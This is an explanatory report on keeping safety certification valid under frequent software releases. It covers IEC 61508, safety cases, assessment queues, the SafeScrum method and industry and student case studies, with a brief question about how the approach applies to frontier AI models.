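# Continuous assurance for frequently updated safety-critical software, and whether it fits frontier AI

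## Why frequent releases are hard to certify

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It runs railway signals, emergency shut-down systems in chemical plants, medical devices and cars. In many industries a maker may sell such software only after certification, a formal decision by an authorised body that a product or process meets a safety standard or regulation. Certification developed for products that changed little for years after assessors examined them. Most other software teams now change their product every few weeks, and some do so many times a day. Continuous assurance is an attempt to combine certification with frequent releases by keeping the safety argument and its evidence valid as the software changes, instead of rebuilding them for each release.

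### What a safety standard asks for

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998. Part 3 covers software, and cars, railways and process plants have their own standards based on IEC 61508. According to *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), safety logic ran on electromechanical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many engineers distrusted the controllers, partly because people could easily modify the software and might introduce new faults each time.

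The standard assigns each safety function (one protective action, such as opening a relief valve) a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a range of tolerable failure rates.

| Level | Chance of failure per call, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
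| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC (2022), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a valve that keeps a pressure vessel from bursting. The valve must open within two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, at SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150. The valve and its controller may therefore fail about once in every 150 times they are needed. If the pressure reached 2.6 bar once every two years, the vessel would burst about once every 300 years instead of once every two.

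Numbers like these suit parts that wear out. A software fault is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever particular inputs trigger it. The third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) accepts that nobody can in general assign a probability to such faults, but it lets a maker claim the target figure if it has met all the requirements. For software, the figure therefore depends on the engineers' choice of methods, their reviews and tests, and the records they kept. Careful work on the previous version is weak evidence that a new edit is free of faults.

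The usual picture of that work is the V-model. Engineers work down the left side of the V, writing the software safety requirements, then the architecture, the system design and the design of each module, and finally the code. They then work up the right side, testing each module, then the modules together, then the whole software, and finally checking it against the safety requirements. They also keep traceability, meaning recorded links from each hazard and requirement to the code, tests and results that address it. Engineers can go through the V many times, but in practice they have tended to make one long pass that ends in a single release. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (Zeller, 2021), written from Siemens, found that makers of safety-critical software still mostly worked this way.

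An independent assessor, a person or body outside the development team, then judges whether the software meets its safety requirements. Certification comes from firms such as exida and the German TÜV companies, not from the IEC itself. How independent the assessor must be depends on the SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's scale, which runs from a separate person to a separate department to a separate organisation. According to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, even a separate organisation can be part of the same company if it has its own management and resources. Assessors also don't read everything. Lundteigen describes interviews and spot checks of the main documents.

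### A safety case, and a change that breaks it

The assessor often examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the pressure vessel, with invented figures, can serve as a small example.

The claim is that the valve opens within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar. The argument is that the delay has only three parts (reading the sensor, deciding in software, moving the valve) and that their worst cases add up to less than two seconds. The evidence is measurements of 0.2 seconds for the sensor, 0.3 for the software and 1.2 for the valve, which total 1.7 seconds.

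Suppose operators complain of false alarms, and a programmer makes the software wait for half a second of steady readings before it acts. The new code works as intended and passes its own tests, but the total is now 2.2 seconds, so the claim is false. A reviewer who looked only at the new code would miss the problem, because the two-second limit comes from the vessel and the valve.

Accident records suggest that assessors have reason to worry about changes, though changes are not the most common cause of incidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems. According to the summary in the IEC's slides, the primary cause was a change made after commissioning in 20% of them and a faulty specification in 44%. The sample is small, and these percentages don't measure how likely a given change is to cause an incident.

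How much work must be redone after a change depends partly on how people interpret the safety standards. Zeller writes that compliance with standards such as IEC 61508 requires recertification after each change of the system. Lundteigen describes a more graded process for plants in operation. The people managing the change first ask whether it could compromise safety, then often return to an earlier phase and redo the work from there. They may have to return to the hazard analysis even for a change to a single number, such as a new setpoint. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change, among the additions to the software part. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected publication date of early 2027.

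### How other software teams release

Scrum organises a small team, typically ten people or fewer, around sprints. A sprint is a fixed period, usually two to four weeks, in which the team builds and tests one increment of software. *The Scrum Guide* (2020) limits sprints to one month and requires each increment to be usable and to meet a written quality standard, the Definition of Done. It also says that the review meeting at the end of a sprint should never be a gate to release. This is hard to reconcile with certification, because a team with an outside assessor needs the assessor's approval before release.

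Four other common terms are often confused. *Continuous Integration* (2024), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, defines continuous integration as a practice in which every member of a team merges changes into the shared code at least daily, and an automated build with tests checks each merge. In continuous delivery, the team also keeps its software ready to release at any time, using a delivery pipeline, an automated sequence that builds, tests and releases software after each change. In continuous deployment, every change that passes through the pipeline goes to users automatically. *Continuous Delivery* (2013), on the same website, points out that a team can practise continuous delivery and still choose to release rarely. DevOps is the broader practice of joining development to operation, so that experience in use feeds quickly into the next version.

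There are good reasons to want frequent releases in safety-critical work too. Zeller mentions new features and market demand, but also security patches, and a known vulnerability stays open while its patch waits for approval. *Continuous delivery*, from Google's DORA research programme on software teams, goes further, arguing that the practice suits safety-critical domains because its purpose is to lower risk. That may well be right about testing and small changes. But the regulated successes it names are in financial services and government, where a bad release seldom injures anyone, and its measures of reliability and availability do not replace a hazard analysis.

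### Four meanings of "frequent"

A company that describes its safety-critical development as frequent or continuous may mean any of four things.

A firm may develop in iterations, which describes how the team plans its work. It may have releasable code, meaning that the latest version builds, passes its tests and could be released. It may have approval to release from whoever has the authority to judge safety. Or it may actually release, so that the new version runs in the customer's plant or car. These can happen at different rates: one firm could run two-week sprints, have releasable code every night, obtain approval twice a year and update its customers once a year.

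The first two don't need an assessor's consent, so success with them is weak evidence about the third. The third also has other obstacles. According to Continuous Delivery (2010), a website on the practice, releasing every good build is usually impossible for embedded products when a software change depends on a hardware change.

### The assessment queue

A queue forms when developers finish releases faster than assessors can assess them. Suppose a full assessment takes one team of assessors six weeks and developers finish a release every three weeks. In a year, the developers produce about 17 releases (52 ÷ 3), but the team can assess only about 9 (52 ÷ 6). In general, if an assessment takes time A and releases come at a shorter interval R, one team can assess a fraction R/A of the releases.

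If the assessors take the releases in order, the backlog keeps growing. The eighth release, ready in week 24, gets its verdict in week 51, by which time the developers have finished nine more. If the assessors skip to the newest version each time, about half the releases never reach users. Hiring a second team clears the backlog, but adding assessors doesn't shorten the delay, so each release still arrives six weeks late, two versions behind the developers' current code.

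The six-week figure is an assumption. Lundteigen estimates that a typical assessment takes one or two people a few days to prepare, plus a visit of a day or two, but that estimate is for plants, which engineers normally assemble from products that are already certified. Why assessments are slow is better documented than how long they take. In Zeller's account, engineers record hazards in spreadsheets, experts work through possible failures by hand, and the safety case is a set of documents that refer to work spread across many tools. Checking that all of this still matches the version about to be released is mostly manual review.

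Bosch explains in *Outdated belief #9* that carmakers employ the assessors who sign off their vehicles. In self-certified industries like this, the delay is mainly the time a company's own staff need to finish and check the evidence. Companies that need outside approval, as many medical device makers do, must also wait for a body whose schedule they don't control.

### Five ways out

Given this arithmetic, only five things can change: when the assessment happens, how much it covers, how much labour it takes, how many releases need one, and how much depends on getting it right before release. Changing any of these could solve the problem, but each solution depends on a condition that may not hold.

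Assessors can work during development instead of after it. Zeller wants them involved throughout, so that each sprint produces the documents they need as well as working code. SafeScrum, an adaptation of Scrum to IEC 61508, builds on a similar idea. Involving assessors earlier shortens the wait at the end, but it does little to reduce the amount of assessment work, since six weeks of work spread over two sprints is still six weeks. Assessors must also stay independent while working closely with the team they are judging.

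They can reassess only what changed. If a change touched a quarter of the safety case and the effort shrank in proportion, a six-week assessment would take a week and a half, and the queue would disappear. This approach depends entirely on change impact analysis, which identifies the requirements, components, tests and safety claims a change could affect. The half-second filter on the pressure reading shows how that analysis can go wrong.

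Engineers can generate safety evidence automatically. In *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe*, Vöst and Wagner (2016) proposed storing the safety analysis alongside the source code, generating tests from it and running them on every build, so that a failed safety test would stop a release just as a failed compilation would. They presented this as a hypothesis, and warned that teams might come to trust the automatic checks so much that they skipped the full re-evaluation still due at intervals. It is also harder to automate checking whether the list of hazards is still complete than to automate repeating a test.

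An authority can approve a range of changes in advance, so that one decision covers many releases. This reduces the number of assessments, even if each takes as long as before. Regulators of medical devices and vehicles have tried versions of this approach. The maker must be able to describe the changes and their limits before making them.

Finally, a maker can detect and reverse faults after release. It sends the new version to a few users first, watches what happens, and goes back to the old version if something looks wrong. For cars and other connected products, it can do this with over-the-air updates, which are software changes sent over a wireless network. The assessment takes just as long, but a mistake in it does less damage so long as the fault shows up early and going back to the old version can stop the harm, neither of which is true when a pressure vessel bursts.

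All five approaches were developed for software with a stated purpose and hazards that engineers could list. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, also change often, and some of the same vocabulary is already applied to them. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes the same kind of structured argument for these models. But it is far from obvious that the approaches fit. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions at all, partly because a trained system's specification is implicit in its training data, where no assessor can check it line by line. Can frontier AI developers use the same five approaches, or does each depend on something that their models lack?

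## SafeScrum: checking an agile method against a safety standard

SafeScrum is a Norwegian attempt to make Scrum compatible with the safety standard IEC 61508, so that assessment can start during development. Scrum is an agile method, meaning that teams work in short iterations and expect requirements to change. Ordinary Scrum has no role for a safety assessor, and IEC 61508 sets out its requirements in the order of the V-model. The idea for SafeScrum came up in 2011, when safety experts met an expert on agile development, according to *SafeScrum*, a short history by SINTEF, the research institute where two of the method's three inventors worked.

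When SafeScrum's inventors searched the web for "Scrum" together with "safety critical", they got only 25 hits, none of them a paper. They had also noticed that getting a product certified was harder than proving that agile development would work. So they limited their question to whether a team can use Scrum and still comply with IEC 61508. They answered it by reading the standard and built no software for the study, so the evidence is three experts' judgement of a text.

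### A first reading of 372 requirements

*The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software* (Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, 2012) describes how three people checked Scrum against part 3 of IEC 61508. One was an expert on safety and software engineering, another a certified safety assessor, and the third an expert on agile development. They went through part 3 item by item, counting bullet points separately, which gave 372 requirements. They marked each requirement "OK", "?" or "Not OK" according to whether a team using Scrum would fulfil it.

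They immediately marked 323 requirements "OK". This is limited evidence that Scrum fits the standard, because Scrum has no rules about programming languages, test coverage or many other things the standard regulates, so it can hardly conflict with them. The other 49 requirements were doubtful or incompatible. The three discussed each doubtful requirement until they could mark it "OK" or "Not OK".

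SafeScrum's inventors then addressed the remaining conflicts together by limiting Scrum to the software development itself. Specialists handle hazard analysis, the choice of SIL, high-level planning and system design outside Scrum, much as they would in a traditional project. The inventors call this separation of concerns.

### A fire alarm's response time, followed through one sprint

Before the first sprint, safety engineers work through the first four phases of the standard's lifecycle: the concept, the scope, the hazard and risk analysis, and the overall safety requirements. For example, engineers working on a fire alarm for a road tunnel might conclude that the controller must sound the alarm within three seconds of a detector reporting smoke.

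A Scrum team normally works from one product backlog, a prioritised list of what the product should do. A SafeScrum team has a safety backlog, which holds the three-second rule, and a functional backlog for ordinary features. The inventors separated the lists because, in their experience, functional requirements change a lot during a project while safety requirements stay fairly stable. Cross-references connect each feature to the safety requirements it affects. For example, if the tunnel's operator wants the controller to copy every detector reading to a server in the control room, someone links that feature to the three-second rule because the copying will use the same processor as the alarm.

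When the team picks the copying feature for a sprint, it also takes on the linked safety requirement. Before writing the code, the programmers write a test that sends the controller a simulated smoke signal while it is copying readings at full speed and checks that the alarm sounds in time. Then they write code until the test passes, and they rerun the test after later changes. They also record which code and which test belong to which requirement, an activity that SafeScrum adds to every sprint.

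Scrum teams hold a short daily meeting in which members report what they finished yesterday, what they plan for today and what problems they face. Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018), in *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, include a fourth question, about whether the completed work affects safety. Suppose a controller passes its test because the simulated server always answers. At the meeting, a programmer says that the controller waits for the server to confirm each reading, and that nobody knows what happens if the network is down. After the meeting, the people with the right knowledge stay behind to work it out. If they can't, they ask a safety expert, and then the assessor.

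Myklebust and colleagues describe a second group, the "Alongside engineering" team, which works in parallel with the programmers. Its independent testers run some of the acceptance tests during the sprint. In this example, they might disconnect the server and time the alarm again. The team can write the new requirement as a safety story, a single sentence in a fixed form: to keep the fire alarm safe, the system must sound it within three seconds even when the server doesn't answer. The story refers to the safety analysis that led to it, so later readers can find the reason for the requirement.

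At the end of the sprint, the team demonstrates the result and validates it twice, once for the functional requirements and once for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS). Items that need more work go back into the backlog. If the RAMS validation reveals a new hazard, the team adds a requirement to the safety backlog. An independent safety validator may take part, and should join the team's later discussion of how the sprint went. The assessor doesn't have to attend every sprint, but the team should involve the assessor quickly if it finds a deviation from the standard or is unsure what the standard requires.

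A final RAMS validation follows the last sprint. The inventors expected it to be less extensive than in other projects, since most of the system would already have been validated in pieces, and they expected this to save time and money in certification. Both expectations are plausible, but the 2012 paper gives no measurements to support them.

The cross-reference looks like the weakest step. If nobody had noticed that copying readings could delay the alarm, the programmers would have had no reason to test the copying and the alarm together, and only the validation at the end of the sprint could have caught the problem. The two backlogs give people a place to record such a link, but they have to find it through change impact analysis, which is itself difficult.

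### The fifteen requirements that remained

The three experts reviewed their list of conflicts again with this process in mind. Fifteen requirements still needed some flexibility from the Scrum team and the assessor.

| Clause of IEC 61508 part 3 | Subject | Requirements | Needing flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Structure of the development process | 9 | 2 |
| 7.3 | Plan for validating software safety | 25 | 2 |
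| 7.4.2 | General requirements on design and development | 50 | 9 |
| 7.4.7 | Testing of software modules | 4 | 1 |
| 7.9 | Verification | 95 | 1 |

Only one of the 95 verification requirements posed a difficulty. Verification, which means checking the output of each step, is a large part of the standard's purpose, and a team can apparently do it in sprints with little trouble.

Stålhane and colleagues also sorted the 15 by theme. Seven concern documentation and proof of conformance, the records that convince an assessor that the team did what the standard requires. Examples include whether a printout of a backlog item can serve as a documented requirement, and whether comments are enough to document the code. The inventors proposed that a photograph of the whiteboard, with a list of who was present, should count as the record of a discussion. They knew from earlier work that auditors for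 ISO 9001, a general quality standard, would accept this, and "at least some" assessors for IEC 61508 had told them they would too.

The other eight have more definite answers. Four are about design, and the team deals with them by settling the high-level architecture before the first sprint. The paper cites a 2009 survey with 280 respondents in which 70% of agile projects did some architecture modelling at the start, although agile purists object to this. Three are about planning. The team keeps one high-level plan, makes a detailed plan for each sprint, and replaces the single verification and validation plan with a series of plans. The last is traceability, which SafeScrum handles with its two linked backlogs.

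The fall from 49 to 15 mostly reflects where the inventors drew the boundary of the Scrum process. According to the paper, the main effect of the second round was to move several conflicting activities outside it. Somebody must still write the validation plan and carry out the hazard analysis, and that work takes as long as it did before. The inventors could have reached zero by moving everything except writing code outside Scrum, but then there would have been little point in using it.

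A year later, in *Safety standards and Scrum*, Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen applied the method to two more standards. They found 6 problematic requirements in IEC 60880, which covers software for the most safety-critical control systems in nuclear plants, and 20 in EN 50128, then the main European standard for railway software. They attributed part of the difference to how the rail standard is written, so the counts don't show that Scrum is three times as hard to use in rail as in nuclear power. For example, all three standards they had checked mention verification, but the wording of the other two allowed them to treat it as outside Scrum. The rail standard also requires a team to plan all the activities of a "phase" before the phase begins. The effect of that rule depends on whether a phase is a sprint or a whole stage of the project, and they decided that it was a sprint.

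The people who judged whether SafeScrum meets the standard also invented it. In the 2012 paper's section on threats to validity, the three of them considered whether they had understood the standard, covered all of it and understood agile development. They answered mainly by pointing to their considerable experience; the assessor among them had certified railway signalling at SIL 4. But they didn't report how often they disagreed, and they didn't ask a second group to repeat the classification. In 2013 they wrote that their ideas rested so far on expert judgement and needed pilot projects with industry. Companies and students have since tried the method.

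Even a perfect count could show only that a SafeScrum team is able to comply with IEC 61508. Reading alone can't establish whether the team's software would be safer than a traditional team's or reach its users sooner.

### Plans, paperwork and the late safety case

Since most of the problems fell under documentation more than any other category, much of the later work on SafeScrum dealt with paperwork. In *Scrum, documentation and the IEC 61508-3:2010 software standard*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues cite an estimate that documents take up to half of all resources in some safety-critical projects. They went through the 31 software documents in the standard's example list and asked how a team could avoid writing each one from scratch. They judged that 16 were largely reusable from one version to the next, that tools could generate nine, such as test reports, and that several others could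 be merged.

Only five documents would be new when a maker recertifies a modified product. Four are needed because something changed or because someone has to validate the result: the modification request, the modification log, the impact analysis and the safety validation report. The fifth is instructions for any new tools. This is a small burden for a team that releases once every few years, but a team that releases every month has to produce these documents every month. The same paper also leaves the analysis of how control and data flow through the program until the system is finished and ready for certification. That is sensible if there is one certification at the end, but the analysis has to be repeated if every release needs approval.

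The paper concludes that the remaining problems come less from the standard's wording than from what the individual assessor will accept as proof. It therefore recommends that developers and the assessor agree, before the project starts, which documents are necessary and in what form. The method then depends on a personal relationship with the assessor. One company in the research project found that trust declined when its certification body replaced several of its assessors.

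An assessor who has advised a team for a year may find it hard to fail its product. The 2013 comparison suggests using one assessor as a "sparring partner" during the project and another for the certification, preferably from the same organisation. This probably helps, but to reject the product the second assessor would have to overrule a colleague's advice, which an assessor from a different organisation would not have to do.

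A safety plan sets out who will do which safety activities, when, and with what tools. In *The Agile Safety Plan* (2016), Myklebust, Stålhane and Lyngby recommend starting it early and adding information as it becomes available, which also lets the certification body schedule its own work. They had seen companies start too late, often because they believed they had to know everything about the project first, and suffer for the delay. IEC 61508 had no concept of a safety plan, so the paper takes its list of contents from a railway standard. The team still defines the architecture and does much of the risk work before the first sprint. If a tool could introduce a fault into the software, or fail to reveal one, the team also needs a certificate or some other assurance for that tool.

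The agile safety case applies the same approach to the final argument. According to SINTEF's history, it became necessary because the safety case sometimes came out as long as six months after the programmers had finished, which is enough time for 13 more two-week sprints. The delay cancelled out whatever the team had gained by developing quickly.

*The Agile Safety Case*, a 2018 book by Myklebust and Stålhane, proposes starting the safety case on the first day of the project and building it up alongside the software. For the tunnel alarm, the team would outline the claim about three seconds before the first sprint. In the sprint that added the server, they would also add the timing tests, the network-failure requirement and the links between them. This should shorten the wait after the last line of code, since there would be less left to write. SINTEF doesn't give a figure for the reduction.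 Some of the wait would remain, because the final validation and the assessor's judgement can't happen until the software is finished.

### What the standards allow

Safety standards did not forbid agile methods even before SafeScrum existed, though people often object that they do. As Stålhane and colleagues pointed out in 2013, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lets developers use any software lifecycle model that meets the objectives and requirements of the relevant clause. The rail standard of the time also mandated no particular lifecycle, and it expected iterations. The IET, a British professional body for engineers, similarly says in a flyer on agile work in safety-related settings that a project must produce suitable evidence in time, and that this does not necessarily rule out agile methods.

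Even if the standard's text permits a method, the method is of little use if nobody will certify the product. SINTEF reports that its researchers discussed SafeScrum with several certification bodies, which it doesn't name, and that in 2015 these bodies said they would accept such an approach. This is encouraging, but accepting an approach in principle is a smaller commitment than certifying a particular product built with it.

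The researchers also presented their work to the committee responsible for IEC 61508. According to SINTEF, a few experts opposed it at the first two meetings, but the committee had accepted the agile approach by 2015. SINTEF says that, as a result, the next edition has more requirements on matters such as regression testing and mentions incremental development. The IEC's own list of changes matches the part about regression testing but does not mention incremental development. The draft that the IEC circulated for voting in 2025 still has a figure of the V-model. It describes specifying the software's safety functions as "an iterative procedure", but the 2010 edition already had that phrase. For a team using SafeScrum, the new edition looks like a modest clarification of something the old one permitted.

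The rail standard has changed more visibly. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, replaced EN 50128 with *Railway Applications* (2023), also known as EN 50716. CENELEC's members had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The new standard adds an annex of guidance on lifecycle models, with worked examples of iterative ones. In one example, the team completes the software requirements and then repeats design, coding and integration three times. In another, it starts designing before the requirements are complete. The annex warns that a late requirement could then force major changes to work that is almost finished.

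Under the annex's conditions, the final outputs must be the same as in a linear project and must meet the same requirements for design, verification and validation. A team that reuses a result from an earlier iteration must make sure that no later change has invalidated it. Each new verification report must consider both the newly added part and the complete document so far.

That last condition could add a lot of reviewing. Suppose a specification grows by one equal part in each of ten iterations. A reviewer who waits until the end reads ten parts, while one who rereads everything after each iteration reads one part, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55. The annex advises structuring the documents so that later iterations affect earlier parts as little as possible. A reviewer who can show that a part is unaffected may not need to study it again, but otherwise shorter iterations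 mean more reviewing in total.

The condition that matters most for frequent release is a final round of testing and validation. Validating during the iterations generally doesn't remove the need for it, because some validation depends on the software as a whole. CENELEC adds that similar constraints would apply to the independent assessment. A railway supplier may therefore develop in two-week sprints, but before each release it still needs a final validation and the validator's authorisation. The standard makes no general exception for urgent security fixes. According to the standard, these fixes need to be fast, but where the software is safety-related, the supplier should still develop, test and validate them thoroughly and get them approved first.

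SafeScrum's inventors, Myklebust and colleagues, say in their 2018 review of agile practices that teams can produce shippable code in safety-critical work, though several critics disagree. They concede that the code is shippable less often than in ordinary software development. They also say continuous integration is harder, because the team may have to finalise a safety case and involve an assessor. They recommend stepwise integration instead, and a team will often complete a few sprints before it has an integrated system to test.

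## What companies, trial projects and interviewed engineers report

When SafeScrum's inventors called for pilot projects, hardly any existed. Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues (2013) report in *Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments* that a 2010 review of agile methods in regulated industries found 14 peer-reviewed papers, only four of them empirical. Since then, researchers have followed several teams that tried to combine sprints with regulation. They learned things no one could learn from reading a standard, such as whether programmers finish their tests before the sprint ends.

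### An audit after every sprint at QUMAS

The most favourable account comes from Fitzgerald and colleagues themselves, who studied QUMAS, a software company in Cork, Ireland. QUMAS had used a waterfall process, one long pass from requirements to release, since its founding in 1994. Its products took a long time to reach the market and each release had a lot of overhead, so over about two years it moved to a modified Scrum, which the researchers call R-Scrum. The researchers interviewed staff from developers up to the chief executive and held six workshops at the company over 15 months, each lasting two to three hours and involving two to four people.

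QUMAS sells software that drug makers and other life-science companies use to manage documents, quality records and applications for regulatory approval. It has to follow rules on matters such as electronic signatures, and to show how it built and tested each feature. But its software doesn't control a machine or a treatment. A fault could damage a record, and people would probably have to make further mistakes before a patient came to harm. QUMAS also isn't subject to IEC 61508. The case is therefore good evidence about regulated software, but less so about safety-critical software.

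The company works in three-week sprints. Its tools link each piece of code to a task and each task to a requirement, and a routine check flags unlinked code as an error. A colleague reviews the code, and a typical build runs more than a thousand automated tests in 40 to 60 minutes. Within three days of a sprint's end, quality staff independent of the developers audit the sprint, usually in half a day. They look for missing links, unfinished tasks and departures from procedure, and write up each problem with an analysis of its cause. The team fixes the problems in a later sprint. Under the old process, audits to approve a release happened about once a year at most.

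QUMAS holds about 17 half-day sprint audits a year, which take eight or nine days in total. They avoid the assessment queue because a half-day audit can't fall behind a three-week sprint. Outside auditors also examine the company's development process about once a month. These audits used to take two days and now take less than one, because the auditors can look up the history of any feature themselves. This saves at least 12 days a year, which is more than the sprint audits take if both kinds of audit occupy similar numbers of people.

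QUMAS also believed it could build and deliver a customer's request in five to six weeks if necessary. This was an estimate, not a record of deliveries, although Fitzgerald and colleagues list a five-week response among their findings. The vice president for development said the company could "theoretically release after every sprint", but the team runs an extra "hardening" sprint before a release, and the quality staff won't approve a release while any issue is open.

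QUMAS clearly achieved one of the four meanings of "frequent", iterative development, and came close to another, having releasable code every three weeks. Its own staff approve releases, so the case provides little evidence about companies that need an outside body's consent. Fitzgerald and colleagues don't report how often QUMAS actually released its software.

Two of the paper's four authors worked at QUMAS, and the researchers sent drafts to their main contacts there for checking. Such checks catch factual errors but also give a company a chance to soften criticism. The difficulties in the paper are mild, such as a feeling that planning had become short-term and trouble writing requirements at the right level of detail.

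### A quality role for SafeScrum

Scrum has no separate quality role. The team looks after quality itself during the sprint, at the daily meeting and in the reviews at the end. Hanssen and colleagues, who invented SafeScrum, tried their method in an industrial case. They report in *Quality assurance in scrum applied to safety critical software* (2016) that these mechanisms were not sufficient for work under IEC 61508. They went back to the standard, consulted an independent assessor and worked with the Scrum team to find out which tasks were missing, then gave those tasks to a new role inside the team.

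*The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a review by Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), describes the person in this role as a team member with relevant safety knowledge who makes sure the team completes its quality assurance tasks, safety plan and safety validation plan. The independent tester and independent assessor remain outside the team.

This is a useful correction to the inventors' initial conclusion that most of the standard's requirements are compatible with Scrum. A team under pressure to finish features may still fail to meet a compatible requirement unless somebody is responsible for it.

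### Hazard analysis by students in Stuttgart

SafeScrum leaves most hazard analysis outside the sprints, which is a problem if the design keeps changing during them. *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Ramadani and Wagner, 2017) tested a variant called S-Scrum that includes the analysis in each sprint. It uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a technique that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For a door controller, an analyst would ask when opening the door, or failing to open it, could be dangerous. STPA can begin with a rough architecture, whereas older techniques, according to Wang and colleagues, start from a complete design.

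Between March 2016 and March 2017, fourteen students at the University of Stuttgart built a smart-home system that included a coffee machine, an automatic parking system, a door opener and a smoke alarm. Each student was scheduled to work 400 hours. They used ordinary Scrum for the first five three-week sprints and then switched to S-Scrum. Wang and colleagues counted what S-Scrum's safety analysis produced in the next two sprints.

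| | Sprint 6 | Sprint 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Software hazards found | 6 | 10 |
| Hazards mitigated | 3 | 6 |
| Safety requirements found | 15 | 24 |
| Safety requirements accepted | 14 | 23 |

In each sprint, the team rejected one safety requirement because of hardware limitations. Every requirement was traceable to a hazard, so the bookkeeping worked.

Wang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that S-Scrum "helps to ensure safety of each release". The researchers counted six hazards in sprint 6, three of which had no mitigation, and ten in sprint 7, four of which had none. If the students had been making a real product, they would have had to hold back the release or argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. The rise from six hazards to ten is also hard to interpret, because it could mean better analysis or a larger system with more that could go wrong. There are no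 safety data from the first five sprints to compare it with.

S-Scrum was modestly less agile than ordinary Scrum. Thirteen students rated 15 aspects of the process from 1 to 5, and S-Scrum scored slightly worse on most of them. The result was strongly negative only for the timing of planning.

Questionnaires and interviews identified six difficulties, several of which concerned the timing of safety work. The team and the safety expert settled the safety requirements in the sprint planning meeting, which was too late to influence some of the design and testing. Planning at the start of each sprint was insufficient, and the preparatory planning that might have helped also came too late. Some developers thought new functions mattered more than safety requirements. The safety expert worked in a different room and kept different hours, so communication was poor. It was often unclear what counted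 as completing a safety requirement.

The researchers responded with two safety experts, one inside the team and one outside, who met every week. They also recommended a pre-planning meeting a week before each sprint and a fixed form for acceptance criteria: given this situation, when this happens, then the system must do that. The team found fewer safety requirements in sprint 10 than in sprint 7, apparently because the new internal expert was still learning and the team completed one round of analysis instead of two. The number rose in sprint 11. Wang and colleagues take this as an improvement in safety, but doing twice as much analysis would also be expected to raise the number.

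During sprints 6 and 7, one researcher was both the safety expert and the product owner, who sets the team's priorities. In a company, that arrangement would remove one of the main conflicts the study was about. The researchers also didn't check the process against IEC 61508. Still, the six difficulties are believable, partly because they reflect badly on a method that two of the three authors had proposed.

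### A Scrum team inside a medical-device project

A team in a large company has less freedom than the students, who could change their process between sprints. Heeager and Nielsen (2020) found this in *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software*, a study of a Danish pharmaceutical company developing a medical device under the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More than 100 people worked on the project, and the software team grew to 30. The team adopted two-week sprints while the rest of the project kept to a V-model with milestones. Over almost two years, the researchers conducted 27 interviews in two rounds, watched meetings and read project documents.

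The company arranged its documents in a hierarchy. The hazard analysis was near the top, and changing it required a long approval process. The software requirements were in the middle. The detailed design was at the bottom, and programmers could revise it during a sprint. If a problem lay in a high-level requirement, however, they had to accept it or start the approval process. Many of these requirements were vague, and others were too specific or contradicted each other. Marketing staff who were not specialists in software requirements had written them at the beginning of the project. The software team eventually persuaded the rest of the project to allow a rewrite, and people were generally happy with the result.

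It is hard to say how much of this delay came from regulation. Heeager and Nielsen attribute the slow changes mainly to regulatory requirements, but they also note that the FDA does not require the V-model. The company had used its own version for years, mostly for hardware, and its managers didn't want to change it. At least some of the delay probably came from habit, which the company could have changed without asking a regulator.

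Testing went worse. Each task needed a colleague's review and unit tests that covered all the conditions and decisions in the code, but programmers often moved on to new functions before finishing either. Managers encouraged this because they wanted new features in the prototype to show to senior management and marketing. According to Heeager and Nielsen, the team never managed to end its sprints with finished, tested software. Leaving this work unfinished saved a little time in the sprint, but many faults then surfaced only in the system test, where correcting them was slower because the rules required a formal report and a documented correction for each one.

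The groups building the hardware and mechanics also interrupted the sprints, often to ask for test scripts. One developer, after half a year at the company, could not remember an iteration without an interruption. Scrum is supposed to protect sprints from this, and the Scrum Master tried to, but some interruptions concerned serious safety problems in the device as a whole and should not have been made to wait.

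The team wrote many documents only to prove compliance, and few people read them. Programmers dealt with safety questions at the daily meeting, around the task board and in short discussions afterwards. These conversations were quicker and may have made the device safer. But if decisions from them didn't reach the documents, an assessor relying on the documents would have judged a somewhat different product from the one the team was building. Heeager and Nielsen don't report whether this happened.

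### How much of a sprint goes to checking

An Italian railway project gives a rough idea of how much time it takes to finish the checks inside the sprint. A university team used four-week sprints to write communication software for a signalling system, including functions at SIL 4. The team wrote code in the first week, tested it in the second, and updated the requirements and design documents in the third. In the fourth, the railway company's experts reviewed the test plans and analysed safety. Checking and documenting therefore took three weeks for every week of programming.

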